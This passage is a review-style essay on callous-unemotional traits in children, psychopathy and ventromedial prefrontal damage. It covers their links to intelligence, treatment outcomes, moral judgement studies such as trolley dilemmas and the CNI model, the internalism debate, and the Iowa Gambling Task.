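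Psychiatrists can also add "with limited prosocial emotions" to a diagnosis of conduct disorder. *Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2023) lists the four signs psychiatrists look for: lack of guilt, lack of empathy, lack of concern about performance, and shallow emotions. The child must show at least two of these persistently, in more than one setting or relationship. A child could therefore qualify through shallow emotions and indifference to schoolwork, without lacking guilt or empathy.

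Conduct disorder is defined by what a child does, such as fighting, stealing and lying. A child can do all of these in a temper and be sorry afterwards. Todorov, Kohls and colleagues (2024), in *Maltreatment and parenting in youth with primary and secondary callous‐unemotional traits*, studied 885 Europeans aged 9 to 18 who had conduct disorder or a milder pattern of defiance and rule-breaking. Only about a third of them (297) were in groups with high CU traits. Still, CU traits and bad behaviour tend to go together. Among the 234 young children in Kaouar's study, all of whom had come to a clinic because of their behaviour, callousness had a correlation of 0.61 with how often they behaved badly.

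### Primary and secondary traits

Researchers call callous-unemotional traits primary in calm children and secondary in anxious ones, a distinction that goes back to the American psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman's work on adults. Karpman thought people with primary psychopathy lacked a conscience by nature, while in secondary psychopathy a damaged relationship with a parent had usually kept one from developing. A later theory holds that repeated trauma leads some children to shut down emotionally to cope. If so, indifference might protect an anxious child from feeling too much, while a calm child might be indifferent because they felt little to begin with.

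Many researchers have therefore used childhood trauma as well as anxiety to identify the secondary kind. Todorov and colleagues tested this approach with a statistical method that groups people with similar scores. Anxiety clearly divided the callous young people into 195 with primary traits and 102 with secondary traits, but maltreatment did not distinguish the two groups. On a scale of emotional abuse from 5 to 25, the primary group averaged 8.8 and the secondary group 9.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Young people without psychiatric problems averaged 6.4. The results for physical abuse and neglect were similar.

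Callous children have suffered more maltreatment than healthy children, but the calm ones may have suffered about as much as the anxious ones. Only 104 of the 297 callous participants answered the questions about maltreatment, too few to rule out a modest difference between the calm and anxious groups.

### Are callous children less intelligent?

Todorov's study also separates callousness from bad conduct better than most. The two callous groups had mean IQs of 94.8 and 95.0. The young people who behaved badly without being callous averaged 94.8 if they were anxious and 94.4 if they were not. The 946 healthy participants averaged 103.8. Conduct disorder therefore went with an IQ about nine points lower, whether or not the young people were callous. The healthy participants came from better-off families, which may explain some of the nine points, but not why callous and other badly behaved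 children scored about the same.

A much smaller study of autistic adolescents found a similar pattern. In *Callous–unemotional traits in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, Carter Leno, Charman and colleagues (2015) gave the parents of 92 British teenagers a short questionnaire about CU traits. In the general population, callousness and conduct problems occur together so often that they are hard to study separately. In this sample, though, 38 teenagers had high CU traits without serious conduct problems. Their mean IQ was 85, almost the same as the 86 of the 41 who had neither. The eight who had both averaged 72.

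Eight people are too few to support firm conclusions, and only four had conduct problems without high CU traits, which was not enough to analyse. Some high scores on the questionnaire may also reflect autism rather than callousness. Just over half of the teenagers scored above a threshold meant to identify the top 6% of the population, and the items included hiding their feelings and not keeping the same friends.

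Allen, Briskman and colleagues (2013), in *Heartless and cunning?*, examined whether CU traits were related to intelligence in 361 young people aged 9 to 18, mostly from disadvantaged families and with varying risks of antisocial behaviour. CU traits had no significant relation to verbal or non-verbal intelligence after the researchers adjusted for antisocial behaviour, hyperactivity and social background. None of the psychopathic traits they measured was associated with higher intelligence.

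The clearest conflicting result comes from *Callous–Unemotional Traits and Intelligence in Children with Externalizing Behavioral Problems*, an Italian study by Fantozzi, Muratori and colleagues (2022). They gave the full Wechsler intelligence scale to 149 children aged 6 to 14 at a clinic for behavioural problems. Most earlier studies had used shortened tests. Children with more CU traits did worse on verbal comprehension (a correlation of −0.34) and on reasoning with patterns (−0.27), but not on working memory or processing speed. The verbal result remained after adjustment for behaviour problems, age, gender and the other parts of the test.

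Even so, the children had roughly average verbal ability. Their mean score for verbal comprehension was 103, and by the study's equation a child who just reached its threshold for high CU traits would be expected to score about 99. Fantozzi and colleagues did not measure family income or parenting, either of which could affect both vocabulary and callousness. They also describe earlier research with different results. In one large community sample, the link between CU traits and intelligence disappeared after adjustment for behaviour problems. In another study, callous children had weaker non-verbal abilities and normal verbal ones, the reverse of what Fantozzi and colleagues found.

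In the largest study, *Callous‐unemotional traits, cognitive functioning, and externalizing problems in a propensity‐matched sample*, Murtha, Perlstein and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 11,868 children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development project in the United States. They then analysed a subset of 1,224, matching children with CU traits to children from similar backgrounds without them. CU traits were associated with aggression and rule-breaking regardless of cognitive ability. The links between cognitive ability and bad behaviour varied with the ability tested and the method of analysis.

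*Clinical research updates* (Kyriakopoulos, Vrigkou and colleagues, 2025) summarises this study and reports that children with lower general ability had higher CU ratings in some of the analyses, so the study does not show that callousness and intelligence are wholly unrelated. The ratings were based on only four questions. Children with higher general ability reported more relational aggression, which means hurting people through their friendships and reputations, while those with better executive function reported less open aggression. These results fit the idea that children use their abilities to pursue whatever aims they have.

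These studies suggest that low IQ goes mainly with conduct problems. Callousness may also be weakly linked to low IQ, particularly to low verbal ability, much like the weak negative correlation with coldness in adults. Effort could explain part of this link, because lack of concern about performance is one of the signs of CU traits, and a child who does not care about doing well may not try hard on an intelligence test. Hwang, Waller and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Antisocial Behavior and Callous-Unemotional Traits*, followed 218 South Korean children through a school year and found that the more callous ones were less engaged with school throughout.

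### From another child's fear to guilt

If callous children understand most things normally, something else must explain why they care so little about others. One theory is that they barely react to other people's distress or to punishment, and so learn much less from either. Other children's tears and adults' scoldings would then fail to make the thought of hurting someone feel bad, and the child would feel little guilt. The Iowa researchers gave a similar account of early frontal damage.

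*Emotion Processing in Children with Conduct Problems and Callous-Unemotional Traits* describes a study in which Mark Dadds and colleagues asked boys from the community to name the emotions in photographs of faces. Boys with more callous-unemotional (CU) traits were worse at recognising fear (a correlation of −0.36). The correlation disappeared (0.05) when the researchers told the boys to look at the eyes, which show fear most clearly, and returned (−0.24) when they told the boys to look at the mouth. So the boys with more CU traits could recognise fear but did not look at the eyes unless told to, much as some adults with psychopathy seem able to empathise when instructed to.

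Later results are less clear-cut. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* describes a study of 73 young people in which callous participants' eyes moved towards the eyes of a fearful face about as readily as other people's did. Muñoz Centifanti, Stickle and colleagues (2021) report in *Reflexive Gaze Shifts and Fear Recognition Deficits in Children with Callous-Unemotional Traits* that earlier attempts to improve children's recognition of fear had no lasting effect.

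The difficulty in recognising fear does not seem to come from low intelligence. In Carter Leno's study of autistic teenagers, those with more CU traits were worse at recognising fear even when IQ was taken into account. They were no worse at working out what other people were thinking.

Children can recognise fear without being disturbed by it, and brain scans come a little closer to measuring whether they are disturbed. In *Association of Callous Traits with Reduced Neural Response to Others’ Pain*, Lockwood, Sebastian and colleagues (2013) showed pictures of people in pain to children with conduct problems, and found weaker brain responses in the more callous children. *Attentional Orientation Patterns toward Emotional Faces and Temperamental Correlates* summarises several studies in which the amygdala responded unusually weakly to fearful faces in badly behaved young people with high CU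 traits, and unusually strongly in those with low CU traits. If that pattern is right, similar behaviour can come from feeling too little or too much. But a more recent study of adolescents found no link between CU traits and the amygdala's response.

Passive avoidance tasks test how people learn from punishment. Participants find out by trial and error which objects earn a reward and which bring a penalty, and must learn to avoid the second kind. *Dysfunction in differential reward-punishment responsiveness in conduct disorder* reports brain scans of 178 adolescents doing such a task, 101 of them with conduct disorder. Among those with the disorder, brain responses to reward and punishment differed less in the more callous adolescents. Irritability had no such association, so the result is not just a sign of being generally difficult.

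A weak brain response to a penalty does not prove that a child fails to learn from it. The evidence on learning is better for antisocial behaviour in general. *Annual Research Review* cites a study that measured how well three-year-olds' bodies learned to anticipate something unpleasant. Those who learned poorly committed more crime as adults. The study tested the children long before anyone could have punished them for a crime, but it did not examine callousness separately.

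Fragkaki, Cima and Meesters (2016), in *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender*, studied guilt in 277 adolescents from the community. When considering antisocial acts, those with high CU traits could name the appropriate moral emotions in other people. But when they imagined committing the acts themselves, they did not report feeling those emotions as other participants did.

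The second half of this result is partly circular, because CU ratings partly measure lack of guilt. The first half is more informative, because the definition doesn't require a callous teenager to know what someone else ought to feel.

Different researchers tested these steps in different children, mostly at a single point in time. The results fit the theory, but nobody has followed the same children from a weak reaction to distress, through poor learning, to a lack of guilt. The theory also fits primary traits better than secondary ones. Fleming and colleagues say the anxious children are probably so sensitive to emotion that they become overwhelmed or withdraw, and therefore miss other people's distress.

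### Can the traits change?

Callous-unemotional (CU) traits are fairly stable. In *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits*, Waaler, Bergseth and colleagues (2024) report correlations of 0.43 to 0.60 between these traits in adolescence and adulthood, which leaves room for many people to change.

Parental warmth is one plausible influence on callousness. Facci, Baroncelli and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Parenting and Children’s Conduct Problems*, surveyed Italian mothers of children aged three to five. Mothers who felt warmer towards their children and praised them more had less callous children, even after adjustment for bad behaviour. Harsh punishment was related to bad behaviour, but not to callousness after a similar adjustment. A survey cannot show which came first, and mothers may find it harder to feel warm towards a cold child.

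Treatment studies are a better test. *Treatment of childhood disruptive behavior disorders and callous-unemotional traits* (Perlstein, Fair and colleagues) combined 60 studies with 9,405 participants, whose average age was ten. Across all treatments, CU traits fell by only 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Treatments that included work with parents reduced them by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.35), or about two points on the 72-point inventory, given the spread of scores in Kaouar's sample. The reduction was also clear when parents did the rating, and parents who have spent months in a programme may want to believe that it worked. But higher-quality studies found a slightly larger effect (0.26), which makes it less likely that wishful ratings explain the whole reduction.

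Programmes designed for callous children may do better. Fleming and colleagues analysed 45 families with a callous, badly behaved child aged three to seven. Over 21 sessions, therapists coached parents to be warmer and to use rewards alongside time-outs, and then to help the child recognise and respond to distress. Callous-unemotional scores fell by about 0.14 points a week, or roughly five points (half a standard deviation) over a typical 36-week course, though this analysis had no untreated group for comparison.

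CU traits fell about as fast in the calm children as in the anxious ones, contrary to Karpman's claim that primary psychopathy offered a therapist "virtually nothing to work with". Among the children who completed treatment, 58% of the calm ones and 36% of the anxious ones scored below the clinical threshold for CU traits three months later. However, parents' ratings of how much the children shared other people's feelings did not improve significantly in either group. The children may have become more considerate without sharing others' feelings much more than before.

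Results for adolescents are patchier. Waaler and colleagues found only eight controlled studies, with 1,290 participants in all. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more CU or psychopathic traits had fallen in the treated group than in the comparison group by the end of each programme. A minus sign means the comparison group did better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

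| Programme | Participants | Adolescents' own ratings | Parents' or carers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multisystemic therapy, England (larger trial) | 584 | 0.12 | 0.37* |
| Multisystemic therapy, Netherlands | 256 | – | 0.21 |
| Functional family therapy, Norway | 159 | – | −0.07 |
| Multisystemic therapy, England (smaller trial) | 108 | 0.05 | 0.44* |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy, US | 66 | 0.24 | – |
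| Coping Power group programme, Italy | 55 | 0.86* | – |
| Training in emotional skills, US | 46 | 0.44 | – |
| Group programme in a residential centre, US | 16 | −0.90 | – |

Multisystemic therapy, which has the most evidence, works with the whole family and with the teenager's wider surroundings. In the larger English trial, its advantage in parents' ratings fell from 0.37 to 0.06 a year after the start and was 0.07 at eighteen months. Its advantage in the teenagers' own ratings grew, reaching a significant 0.27 at eighteen months. The Italian programme showed the biggest improvement, but its study was small and did not assign participants at random.

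In the analysis by Perlstein and colleagues, treatment reduced disruptive behaviour about as much in children with high CU traits (1.08 standard deviations) as in other children (1.01). But the callous children had started with much worse behaviour (a gap of 1.18) and still behaved worse at the end (0.73). A clinician who looked only at their behaviour after treatment might wrongly conclude that it had not helped them. The estimates are imprecise, and few of the studies were randomised trials. Among adolescents the comparison is unclear. In the Dutch trial, for example, multisystemic therapy reduced bad behaviour more than ordinary care did, but only in teenagers with fewer psychopathic traits.

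Many callous children improve somewhat, unlike the woman from Iowa, whose behaviour did not improve in residential care. The parent programmes that helped focused on warmth, rewards and attention to feelings rather than on improving children's reasoning. Todorov's callous participants had no IQ deficit compared with other badly behaved young people. Callousness can therefore be largely separate from intelligence and still respond to how adults treat a child.

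## Do these people still know right from wrong?

Many adults with frontal damage, dementia or psychopathy can say what is right, just as the callous teenagers could name the appropriate moral emotions. Their judgments about particular acts are less reliably normal, and researchers disagree about what the unusual judgments mean.

### What EVR still knew

In *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*, Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether EVR, whose life had fallen apart after brain surgery, still knew how people should behave. Antonio Damasio describes the study's five tasks in *Descartes' Error* (1994), where he calls EVR "Elliot".

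| Task | What EVR had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Suggest ways out of four social predicaments, such as having broken a spouse's flower pot | No deficit, with or without prompting |
| Awareness of consequences | Continue four stories about temptation, such as a bank teller handing over too much money | Better than the comparison group |
| Means and ends | Explain how characters in ten stories reached a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood | Impeccable |
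| Predicting outcomes | Choose which of three cartoons shows what happens next, 30 times | Same as the comparison group |
| Moral reasoning | Resolve dilemmas such as whether Heinz should steal the drug, and justify the answer | Between stages 4 and 5 |

The last result means that EVR reasoned partly from duties to society and partly from the idea of a social contract, which is the fifth stage. Only about 11% of middle-class American men reach that stage by age 36. Paul Eslinger also asked EVR whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be caught, and EVR answered much as the laboratory staff would have.

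Damasio points out that only the moral dilemmas required EVR to choose, while in the other tasks he only had to list possibilities. After one session in which he had produced plenty of sensible options, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" The tests were also almost entirely verbal, and nobody reacted to his answers, whereas in real life each choice provokes a response that calls for another choice. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, EVR also said that subjects that had once stirred strong emotion in him no longer caused any reaction.

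A later study found that people with vmPFC damage have gaps in their social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 such patients, most of them Vietnam veterans, with nine people who had damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex and 23 healthy people. Participants answered 37 questions about drawings and short phrases, such as which face expressed the same emotion as a gesture. Healthy people averaged 24.6 correct answers, patients with vmPFC damage on one side 20.6, and those with damage on both sides 17.8. The difference between healthy people and patients with one-sided damage could be due to chance. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers.

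The patients did badly on two of the four parts, which involved matching emotions and filling in the missing panel of a cartoon. They did about as well as healthy people at predicting what would happen next, the only part that Saver and Damasio had given EVR. His normal score therefore doesn't show whether he could read other people's emotions.

Failing to read an emotion is different from not knowing a moral rule. A man who does not notice that his wife is upset may still know that he shouldn't upset her. But the rule won't help him much if he can't tell when he is breaking it. Across all the patients, those with lower scores behaved more abnormally during testing (correlation of −0.47).

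### Moral wrongs and broken conventions

B.W. passed a version of the standard test of whether someone can tell moral rules from conventions. The test relies on what *Psychopaths and blame* calls authority-independence, meaning that an authority can suspend a convention but cannot make a moral wrong acceptable. For example, children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting someone would be wrong even with the teacher's permission.

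In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair gave this test to psychiatric patients whom the law classed as having psychopathic disorder. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* recounts that they struggled to tell the two kinds of rule apart. Unexpectedly, they tended to say that every act on the list was wrong, whatever anyone in authority said. Blair attributed their difficulty to a lack of empathy. If a victim's suffering means nothing to a person, it gives them no reason to treat hitting differently from talking. But a patient who hopes to be released also has a motive to condemn everything.

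In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 offenders a list of acts, told them that half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify that half. The offenders' total psychopathy scores were unrelated to how well they did, but IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits were related to it. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

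This design has its own weakness, because telling people that half of the acts are moral wrongs gives away part of the answer. Someone could do well by picking the most serious offences, without understanding why permission matters for one kind of rule and not the other. The result is good evidence that people with psychopathy can sort the acts correctly, but weaker evidence that they understand the difference.

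They may have a narrower problem with judging acts that frighten people. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, asked 40 volunteers how acceptable it would be to make various remarks to someone. Those with more psychopathic traits were more tolerant of frightening remarks such as "You better watch your back" (a correlation of 0.35). On a separate questionnaire about moral principles, they cared only slightly less about harm (−0.13), a difference that could be due to chance.

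The two questionnaires differ in many ways, so in a second study Cardinale and Marsh wrote eight scenarios with four versions each. The versions differed only in whether the victim was hurt, frightened, both or neither. Psychopathic traits again affected judgements about causing fear but had little effect on judgements about physical harm. In a third study, judgements about causing fear predicted who used aggression to get what they wanted.

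These were small samples of students and local people, few of whom would qualify as having psychopathy. But the finding fits a remark that Cardinale and Marsh quote from a sex offender with psychopathy. He knew his victims were frightened but didn't see what was bad about it, and he explained his lack of sympathy by saying, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant".

### The footbridge dilemma

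Most research on moral judgement in these groups uses sacrificial dilemmas. In the best known, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people find diverting it acceptable. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people reject this, although the numbers are the same. Psychologists call dilemmas like the footbridge personal, because one person directly injures another, and dilemmas like the diverted trolley impersonal.

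In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and others gave a set of such dilemmas to six people with vmPFC damage on both sides, 12 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The three groups gave similar answers to the impersonal dilemmas. When the dilemma was personal and the harm would save several lives, the vmPFC patients were more likely to say they would cause the harm. They still rejected self-serving acts, such as pushing an annoying boss off a building, about as often as healthy people did.

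All six patients had unusually weak bodily reactions to emotional pictures. This suggests that revulsion normally stops people from pushing the man, and that the patients felt too little of it. Six is a very small group, but brain damage in general is unlikely to explain the result. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, report that damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, changes moral decisions in the opposite direction.

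If a lack of revulsion explains the vmPFC patients' answers, people with psychopathy should answer the same way. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), gave 21 dilemmas to 14 Dutch offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly. Only seven of the men with psychopathy had IQ scores on file, and these averaged 82, so ordinary answers do not seem to require high intelligence.

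With only 14 men, though, the study could have missed a real difference. Eleven of the personal dilemmas involved harming one person to help others. The men with psychopathy were the group most willing to cause the harm in eight of these, and in four the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues also set the threshold for psychopathy at 26 points on the checklist, below the usual 30.

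The dilemmas cannot support the title's claim that these men "don't care". That claim rests on their crimes, their checklist scores and a stress test in which their levels of the hormone cortisol did not rise significantly. Cima and colleagues also took the men's ordinary answers as evidence that moral judgement doesn't depend on emotion, but people can reach the same verdict in different ways.

When Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld pooled studies of psychopathy and moral judgement in 2018, they did find a link, but it was much too weak to support the idea that people with psychopathy cannot tell right from wrong. Combining all psychopathic traits into one score may also hide larger effects. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, the four groups of traits on the checklist had contrasting associations with moral decisions, which could partly cancel out.

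Some people may also have learned to give acceptable answers. SPSP's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?* reports that young offenders show a broader range of unusual moral reasoning than adults with psychopathic traits do. The adults' moral reasoning may have matured, or they may have become better at making a good impression.

Tassy and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the wording of the questions. In their study, psychopathic traits were linked to students' choices but not to their moral judgments, and they argue that Cima's offenders gave ordinary answers because they were asked whether the act was moral. But according to Cima's description of the method, the offenders were asked "Would you …?", so wording cannot reconcile these studies in the way Tassy and colleagues suggest.

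But it does affect people's answers. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, describe an experiment in which 69% of people judged acts like pushing the man to be wrong. The other 31% presumably thought them permissible, but only 8% said they would do them.

### What does it mean to sacrifice one for five?

Researchers often call the decision to push the man "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The label implies that a patient with brain damage or a callous offender who makes this choice is unusually committed to the general good, which is hard to believe of someone who neglects or exploits the people around them.

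Kahane and Shackel argue that the answers do not support this description. Utilitarianism, as usually understood, requires pushing the man, but someone who calls it "appropriate" may mean only that it is allowed, not required. Answers to "Would you?" are even less informative, because they are predictions about what the person would do. A squeamish utilitarian might say no, and someone who thinks pushing the man is wrong might still say yes.

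Many of the dilemmas are also unsuitable for testing utilitarian judgment. Kahane and Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify a widely used set, from which Koenigs's group took theirs. Only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones involved a conflict between good consequences and a moral duty. In others, such as the one about the annoying boss, the conflict is between self-interest and duty. Saying yes to that dilemma is selfish rather than utilitarian.

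Even in a well-designed dilemma, two people can choose the same sacrifice for different reasons. Patil et al. (2021) note that one may have thought harder about how many lives it would save, while the other is less bothered by causing harm.

The CNI model separates these possibilities by estimating sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). *Beyond Trolleyology* illustrates it with four versions of a dilemma about a hospital director whose foreign volunteer has caught a rare virus. In two versions, a medicine would stop the virus from spreading but kill the volunteer. In the other two, the volunteer will die unless the director lets her leave quarantine to go home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. A moral norm forbids action in the first pair and requires it in the second. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to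 children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, so stopping its spread would save lives only when it is deadly.

The model assumes that a person follows the consequences with probability C. If not, they follow the norm with probability N. If they follow neither, they choose inaction with probability I. This gives a formula for how often they should support action in each version:

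| What the norm does | Benefits of acting | Probability of supporting action |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids action | Greater than the costs | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Forbids action | Smaller than the costs | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Requires action | Greater than the costs | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Requires action | Smaller than the costs | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves C. A director who would give the lethal medicine 50% of the time when the virus is deadly, and 20% of the time when it causes cramps, has a C of 0.3. Ordinary trolley studies use only dilemmas like the first row, so they don't allow this comparison. In those studies, someone who decided by coin toss would look like a utilitarian, because they would push the man off the footbridge half the time, more often than most people do. In the CNI model, that person's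 C and N would both be zero.

When Bertram Gawronski's group introduced the model in 2017, they found that people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms and less inclined towards inaction. They were no more sensitive to consequences, and if anything less. This counts strongly against the idea that they sacrifice one person out of concern for the other five. The inaction result is the least certain, because those scores are not very stable. When American online workers repeated the dilemmas a month later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.41 for inaction, compared with 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms. Most participants in these studies were members of the public, so the results may not apply to prisoners with high checklist scores.

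### Judgement in frontotemporal dementia

The 2026 review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* covers 17 studies, 12 of them on bvFTD. It concludes that people with bvFTD consistently favour utilitarian choices, while people with Alzheimer's disease typically remain reluctant to harm someone directly. In one of the studies, 11 people with bvFTD were more willing than people with Alzheimer's disease or healthy people to cause harm in a personal dilemma, but not in an impersonal one. They also had weaker bodily reactions and expressed less discomfort.

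The individual studies are less consistent than that conclusion implies. In one of the larger ones, 26 people with bvFTD made the same choices as healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, but about 16 of the 26 said they felt "extremely good" after deciding dilemmas that most people find distressing. Recording only their choices would not have revealed this difference.

People with bvFTD who choose the sacrifice may do so for reasons other than coldness. Seven patients in one study explained their choices mainly in terms of kindness, altruism and following rules. Seven people are too few to generalise from, and someone can give kind reasons in a study and still neglect their family. But the finding shows why we can't assume that the same answer always has the same cause.

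The change in judgement is clearer in tasks about blame. Suppose one person tries to poison a colleague and fails, while another poisons a colleague by accident. Healthy people weigh the intention heavily. In two studies, people with bvFTD were more lenient than healthy people towards the failed attempt and harsher towards the accident, as if the result mattered more to them than the intention. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found the opposite for accidental harm in offenders with psychopathy, who judged it more leniently than other offenders did. Both groups would still agree that poisoning people is wrong.

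### Can someone judge an act wrong and feel no pull to avoid it?

Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always motivates at least a little, so they would say that no test of this kind could show that a person knows right from wrong but is completely unmoved by that knowledge.

In 2003, Adina Roskies proposed people who acquired vmPFC damage as adults as counterexamples to internalism. They reason about moral questions much as other people do, as EVR's results show, but their conduct suggests that their moral judgements do not motivate them. They also lack the sweating response that emotional pictures produce in healthy people, and Roskies took its absence as a sign that they lack the motivation. If she is right, they make moral judgements without being motivated by them, and internalism is false.

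One reply is that these patients use moral words without fully meaning them. When they call stealing "wrong", they may mean only that other people call it wrong, much as someone blind from birth could name colours correctly with the help of a machine. Roskies answers that the patients learned moral concepts in the ordinary way and used them for decades. Nothing about their injury suggests that they have forgotten what the words mean, and EVR could justify his answers in detail. Her answer is less convincing for people with psychopathy or early brain damage, who may never have acquired the full concepts. Michael Cholbi objected in 2006 that her answer begs the question, because a person's motivation is part of our evidence for what they believe.

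Other internalists accept that the patients make moral judgements but restrict the theory to people who are practically rational, meaning roughly that they do what they think they have good reason to do. Roskies objects that this makes internalism trivial, since anyone who is unmoved can be called irrational. But EVR also failed to look after his own interests, which is an independent reason to call him irrational in this sense.

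Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine questioned the evidence itself in 2008. Internalism is most plausible for a person's judgment about what they should do now, but the tests asked mostly about hypothetical situations. EVR's remark that he still wouldn't know what to do suggests that he sometimes reached no such judgment. Kennett and Fine also doubted that the absence of a sweating response to pictures proves a lack of moral motivation.

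Later experiments make Roskies's argument harder to defend. Koenigs's patients gave unusual answers to personal dilemmas, so their moral judgement was not entirely intact. Lockwood's patients were less willing to work for a stranger but still accepted many of the offers, so their motivation to help was reduced but not absent. This reduced motivation is a problem for anyone who thinks that moral judgement reliably brings enough motivation to affect conduct, but it does not refute internalists who claim only that it brings some. To refute them, researchers would need to find a patient who sincerely concludes "I ought to help this person now" but feels no inclination to do so. None of these experiments measured both the judgement and the inclination.

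## Is the failure one of caring about others or of practical reasoning?

Someone who simply stopped caring about other people should be able to lie and cheat when it benefited them, and still save money and keep a job. Few of the people in this literature live like that. EVR lost all his savings, G.K. signed his own vandalism, and prisoners with psychopathy failed to avoid prison.

People with psychopathy or frontal brain damage may lack practical reasoning, which is the ability to work out what to do, weigh later consequences against immediate ones, and carry out a plan. IQ tests don't measure this ability, and these people's treatment of others would be one effect of lacking it. If poor practical reasoning is the problem, they should harm themselves about as readily as they harm others. If they have only lost concern for others, they should still look after their own interests, as Lockwood's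 vmPFC patients did when they worked normally for their own rewards. But that task involved squeezing a handle for a stated sum, which takes no foresight, whereas EVR's troubles came from decisions whose harmful effects appeared much later.

### Somatic markers and the gambling task

Antonio Damasio explains such decisions with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with a racing heart or sweating palms, and the vmPFC links that reaction to the kind of situation that caused it. When the person later considers a similar option, the vmPFC revives the reaction, or the brain's record of it, so the option feels bad before the person has reasoned about it. The person can then reject bad options quickly and think about the few that remain. Without these signals, all the options seem about equally good, which would explain both EVR's disastrous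 investment and the hours he spent comparing brands.

Damasio's group designed the Iowa Gambling Task to detect this problem in the laboratory. It is the card game that B.W. and the two patients injured in infancy failed. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, lent each player $2,000 in play money and asked them to make as much profit as they could from four decks. Players did not know the penalties in advance, or that the game would end after 100 cards. Ten cards from each deck had these results:

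| Deck | Pay | Number of penalties | Total penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $1,000 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $500 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $500 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

On average, a card from A or B costs $25 and a card from C or D earns $25. A player who drew only from the bad decks would lose $2,500, more than the loan.

The 44 healthy players tried all four decks, favoured A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. EVR and six similar patients began the same way but kept going back to A and B. After a heavy loss they avoided the deck for a few turns, as healthy people do, and then returned to it. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, though several had poor memories. EVR repeated the game three times over the following months and never improved.

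Nobody else wins or loses in this game, so a lack of concern for others cannot explain the patients' losses. Something else has failed too, at least in these patients. The study cannot show how common the problem is after vmPFC damage, because the researchers chose patients who already had a record of bad decisions.

The patients did respond to penalties. In a version of the task where penalties came at once and rewards came later, the immediate penalties influenced them more than the delayed rewards. Bechara and colleagues therefore described the patients as having "myopia" for the future, whether good or bad, and offered two explanations. The patients might be unable to keep future outcomes in mind long enough to reason about them, which would be a failure of capability. Or they might picture the outcomes clearly but attach no value to them. Early results favoured the second explanation,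 or a mixture of the two. If the second is right, the patients may reason perfectly well but care too little about their own future.

### What do the players know?

In 1997, Bechara's group reported that healthy players began to choose well, and to sweat when about to draw from a bad deck, before they could explain why. The group inferred that bodily signals can guide a decision without conscious knowledge.

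The players may have known more than they told the researchers, who had asked open-ended questions about what players knew and felt. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, used a more probing questionnaire. Their players had to rate each deck, give their reasons, and estimate its average result over ten cards, as *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes. These players knew the better strategy more reliably than they followed it.

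Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured sweating. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured sweating in healthy players and questioned them after every ten cards. After about 40 cards, most knew enough to choose well. Until they had this knowledge, they sweated no differently before choosing from a bad deck than from a good one. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* raises the more basic objection that there is overwhelming evidence against bodily responses playing an important part in producing emotions.

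The case that unconscious bodily signals guide players' choices now looks weak, but the finding that the patients lose still stands. In the 1997 experiment, three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. This result is more striking if healthy players win because they know which decks pay, since these three patients had the same knowledge and did not use it.

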